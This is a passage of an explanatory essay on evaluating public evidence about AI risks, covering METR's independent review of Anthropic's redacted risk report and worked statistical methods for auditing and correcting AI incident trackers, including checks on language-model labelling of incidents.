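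Readers cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its opinion still counts as corroboration, because it is well informed and comes from people with unusual access.

How much weight the assessment deserves depends partly on METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but supplied free use of its models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a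 research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The October terms settled the question of a veto a month after Gyges wrote, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of examiners stationed in large banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

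In its reports, METR criticises Anthropic's own assessment and draws attention to the redactions, which is some evidence that it has not been lenient. Involving other evaluators would still help. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.) A repeatable test would let a second organisation check whether it reaches the same conclusion as METR.

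### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive. It described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions can serve safety if faster competition leaves everyone less time for precautions, but they also protect Anthropic's lead. A reader who sees only a blacked-out passage can't tell which purpose it served. Letting the assessor say whether a redaction was justified is a reasonable remedy if the assessor feels free to object.

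Neither reason covers everything that companies leave out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

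METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

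The public sentence was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, and no outsider could have shown that it left out a doubt. Publishing the doubt would have done Anthropic little harm, since a rival would learn nothing about training a model from the words "it seems plausible".

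## How can a researcher correct and combine the public evidence?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often criminals use AI to clone a voice and trick someone into sending money. A tracker compiled from news reports lists 500 such frauds in one country. The researcher can work in six steps:

1. Fix the claim and its dates. "Voice cloning fraud is common" is too vague to check, but "there were at least 1,000 such frauds here in 2024 and 2025" can be right or wrong.
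2. List the sources, including any that might count against the claim.
3. Trace each source to its origin, and treat sources with the same origin as one.
4. Audit the tracker by estimating its precision and recall.
5. Correct the count for the errors the audit has measured.
6. State what remains unknown and whether it could change the answer.

A researcher has to state the claim before seeing the counts, because otherwise they could choose the dates or definition that give the most striking result.

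### When do several sources count as one?

Ten news articles based on one company's blog post count as one source, because if the post is wrong, all ten articles are wrong too. They show only that the company made the claim. Two sources are independent if their evidence for a fact was produced separately, as with a bank's record of a transfer and a recording of the phone call that led to it.

The researcher can trace a claim to its origin by following links and citations back to someone who explains how they know it. Where there are no links, identical quotations and figures suggest a common origin. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt name, is stronger evidence of copying. An article that adds its own interview is independent only on the facts the interview covers.

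To find matching records for their registry of AI agent failures, Kumar and colleagues looked for those with the same identifier, source or quotation, the same company and date, or similar titles. A person reviewed every proposed match.

Reports of different events can also depend on one another if they come from the same publisher. One research website supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. If all 336 records are independent, the 95% interval for the share with realised harm is 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues treated records from the same website as a group, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. For estimating this share, the 336 records are therefore about as informative as 50 independent ones.

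Automatic trackers can fail to correct for this problem. The OECD's monitor labels each event by a majority of its articles, so if eight of ten articles reprint one news agency's story, that story counts eight times.

### Auditing the tracker

To estimate precision, the researcher picks 100 of the 500 fraud entries at random and checks them against primary sources, such as court records and police statements. If 92 are correct, the estimated precision is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%. The other eight might be duplicates, or frauds in which the caller imitated a voice without AI.

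Estimating recall requires a list of events compiled without the tracker's help. Suppose the researcher draws 40 confirmed cases at random from police files and finds 14 of them in the tracker. Recall is 35%, with an interval of about 22% to 50%. The corrected count is:

entries × precision / recall = 500 × 0.92 / 0.35 ≈ 1,300

The uncertainty about recall has a large effect on the result:

| Recall | Estimated number of frauds |
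|---|---|
| 22% | about 2,100 |
| 35% | about 1,300 |
| 50% | about 900 |

There were therefore probably at least 1,000 frauds, but the interval includes recall values above 46%, which would put the total below 1,000.

Precision affects the estimate much less than recall does. With recall fixed at 35%, the precision limits of 85% and 96% give about 1,210 and 1,370 frauds. The researcher should therefore put any extra effort into the police files. If the researcher checked 160 cases and found 56 in the tracker, recall would still be 35%, but the estimated range would narrow to about 1,080 to 1,640 frauds, which is enough to support the claim.

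### When the correction fails

This calculation is a form of capture-recapture, so it fails if the independent list is biased. Victims who lose large sums may be more likely both to go to the police and to interest a journalist. Suppose only 20% of victims go to the police, and the tracker contains 35% of their cases but only 10% of the others. The tracker's true recall is then 15% (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10%), and the true number of frauds is about 3,100. That is far outside the range in the table, which accounts only for chance, not for bias in the list.

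The correction can also give the wrong trend if recall changes over time. Suppose the 40 police cases divide equally between the two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the tracker | 200 | 300 |
| Correct entries, at 92% precision | 184 | 276 |
| Police cases found in the tracker | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Recall | 25% | 45% |
| Estimated number of frauds | about 740 | about 610 |

The tracker's count rises by half, but the estimated number of frauds falls by about a sixth. Applying the overall recall of 35% to both years would instead give a 50% rise. However, 20 cases a year are too few to show that recall changed, since the intervals are 11% to 47% for 2024 and 26% to 66% for 2025.

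Missed matches also inflate the estimate, as in capture-recapture generally. If two of the 26 "missing" police cases turned out to be in the tracker under a different name or date, the estimate would fall to 1,150.

A researcher can check a count against a source with the opposite bias. Suppose the country's banks recorded 4,000 frauds in which a caller pretended to be someone the victim knew. That figure overstates voice cloning because it includes callers who used their own voices. The tracker's roughly 460 correct entries understate it because they leave out cases no journalist reported. The true number is then between about 460 and 4,000.

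These limits hold only if the researcher is right about the direction of each bias. If many victims never tell their bank, even 4,000 could be too low. The researcher might conclude that there were probably between 900 and 2,100 frauds if the police cases are typical, and more if the tracker is more likely to miss victims who did not go to the police.

### Can AI compile the evidence?

Reading every report by hand takes a long time, so some trackers use language models to label them. MIT tested this in June 2026 for its AI Incident Tracker, which relabels AIID's reports. Two experts independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including by the severity and cause of the harm, then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. MIT compared eight language models' labels with these.

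The experts often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity, cause and broad type of risk at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

The models did worst at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus at least as much as the experts agreed with each other on all five classifications.

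This evidence is encouraging but weak. MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. For three of the five classifications, each incident had only one rating, so changing a single label would move the share of matching labels by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some incidents for testing.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two experts agree on seven of ten incidents and settle each of the other three by adopting one expert's label. The experts then match the consensus on an average of 8.5 incidents. A model that matches the consensus on seven equals the agreement between the experts but does worse than the average expert.

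MIT says on the tracker's website that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also advises readers to treat patterns and trends as indicative and to check them with further analysis, which is sensible because the June test was small.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar result when they used a model to match incidents to their monitoring questions. The model's agreement with people averaged 0.69 on injuries from autonomous vehicles, compared with 0.56 between people. On chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Only three or four people rated each topic, and the researchers call the test a sanity check. They suspect that one case of perfect agreement between a person and the model occurred because labels leaked during the rating.

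A total can be right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used language models to find incidents in which people had relied too much on AI. One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The models and the researcher each counted 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 were the same, so precision and recall were both about 70%. (The paper also describes half of the sample as cases that the models had labelled as overreliance, which does not fit a count of 37.)

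Several models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of security risks, a human reviewer overrode the models' consensus on 553 of 1,200 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer was the project's author and worked alone, and the categories were ambiguous, so some of these decisions may be wrong. But the high rate shows that a vote among models cannot replace human checks.

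Searching for documents is a different task from labelling them. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent's search with their own for the six companies that did not write reports. On average, the agent added material for 13 indicators per company, but for eight it missed information that the researchers had found.

The agent did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models after release, where the relevant facts are often scattered across many pages. It did worst on training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues think this is because those facts require a close reading of a few documents.

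The researchers mostly erred by omission, while the agent also returned passages that looked relevant but were not. Wan and colleagues therefore reviewed every item the agent found, often using expert knowledge to decide whether it counted. The agent used Claude 4, and a current agent would probably miss less, but AI search is still most useful for finding candidates that a person then checks.

### Why agreement does not remove bias

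High agreement between coders shows that they interpret the reports the same way, but not that the reports are accurate or typical. MIT told its experts to use only the reports, so if a journalist had wrongly blamed AI for an accident, both experts could have repeated the mistake and agreed with each other.

Coders also can't classify events that never entered the database. In the earlier imaginary tracker of dramatic and diffuse harms, two perfect coders would both report that 80% of the genuine entries were dramatic, although the true share among all harms was 25%. Allmendinger and colleagues' main model closely matched a human coder, but they acknowledge that their incident data miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

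Agreement between coders is weaker evidence when they are likely to make the same mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models as coders, which agreed at 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk. Models from one developer may share blind spots, so the comparison with a human is more informative.

### Which biases can a researcher correct?

The remedy depends on where the missing information is:

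| Remedy | Problems it can reduce | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Duplicates, wrong entries, late reports, growth in use, known rates of coding error | A checked sample, records of past delays, figures for exposure |
| A new source | Events that journalists ignored, harms in neglected countries or languages, slow and private harms | Police or hospital records, surveys, searches in local languages |
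| Access to the company | Failures that only staff saw, the number of test runs, whether a safeguard was on | Internal logs and reports, interviews with staff |

Researchers can use statistics to rescale a count, but not to recover a kind of event that is missing from the data. If a tracker has no cases of wrongly refused benefits, dividing by its recall still gives zero. The corrected figure of 1,300 frauds also wouldn't show who the missing victims were or how much they lost.

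A new source can fill such a gap. A survey of randomly chosen adults could reach victims who went to neither the police nor the press, although some would not know whether the voice was a clone. But filling one gap can make a tracker's coverage less even. After Atherton's search, Kosovo could look worse than neighbouring countries whose news nobody has searched as carefully.

Neither remedy helps with incidents that developers record only in internal databases, which outsiders cannot analyse (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). A statistical model would have to make assumptions about the very thing the researcher wants to find out.

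Even with access to a company's logs, researchers may not be able to verify what happened. Paeth and colleagues note that logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. It may also be impossible to establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. They conclude that some information would be missing even if reporting were mandatory.

### What should a good tracker publish?

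Dated snapshots let other researchers repeat an audit on the same data. AIID offers downloadable copies of its database, which are useful because its editors may revise the titles of older incidents. Kumar and colleagues froze a copy of their registry for their study and give each record a permanent identifier that they never reuse.

A tracker also needs a code for "unknown" that is separate from "no". For 390 of the 487 records in the agent registry, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed. Recording these as cases without safeguards would make AI agents look almost unprotected. Allmendinger and colleagues require an exact quotation for every label, and their coders enter "unknown" if there isn't one.

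Separate codes also let a researcher put bounds on a result, as with the zeros in the White House study. Suppose that in the fraud audit, five of the eight entries not counted as correct were ones the researcher could not check. Precision in the sample would then be between 92% and 97%.

Kumar and colleagues did something similar with 113 records in which it was debatable whether an AI agent had acted. By their labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved realised harm. They then reclassified the debatable records to make that share as low as possible, and again to make it as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%.

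Trackers should give the companies they cover a right of reply. Replies raised scores in the 2025 transparency index, most of all for AI21 Labs, which gained 19 points. But a company has little reason to report points it did not deserve, so replies mostly correct errors that hurt the company. Trackers can reduce this bias by requiring public evidence for each change and inviting challenges from critics and people harmed by the systems.

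Finally, a tracker should publish its corrections, with the date and reason for each. Without this record, if the fraud tracker fell from 500 entries to 460, readers could not tell whether its editors had removed mistakes or given in to complaints. It also helps if someone without a commercial interest handles disputes. Kumar and colleagues plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the registry in September 2026.
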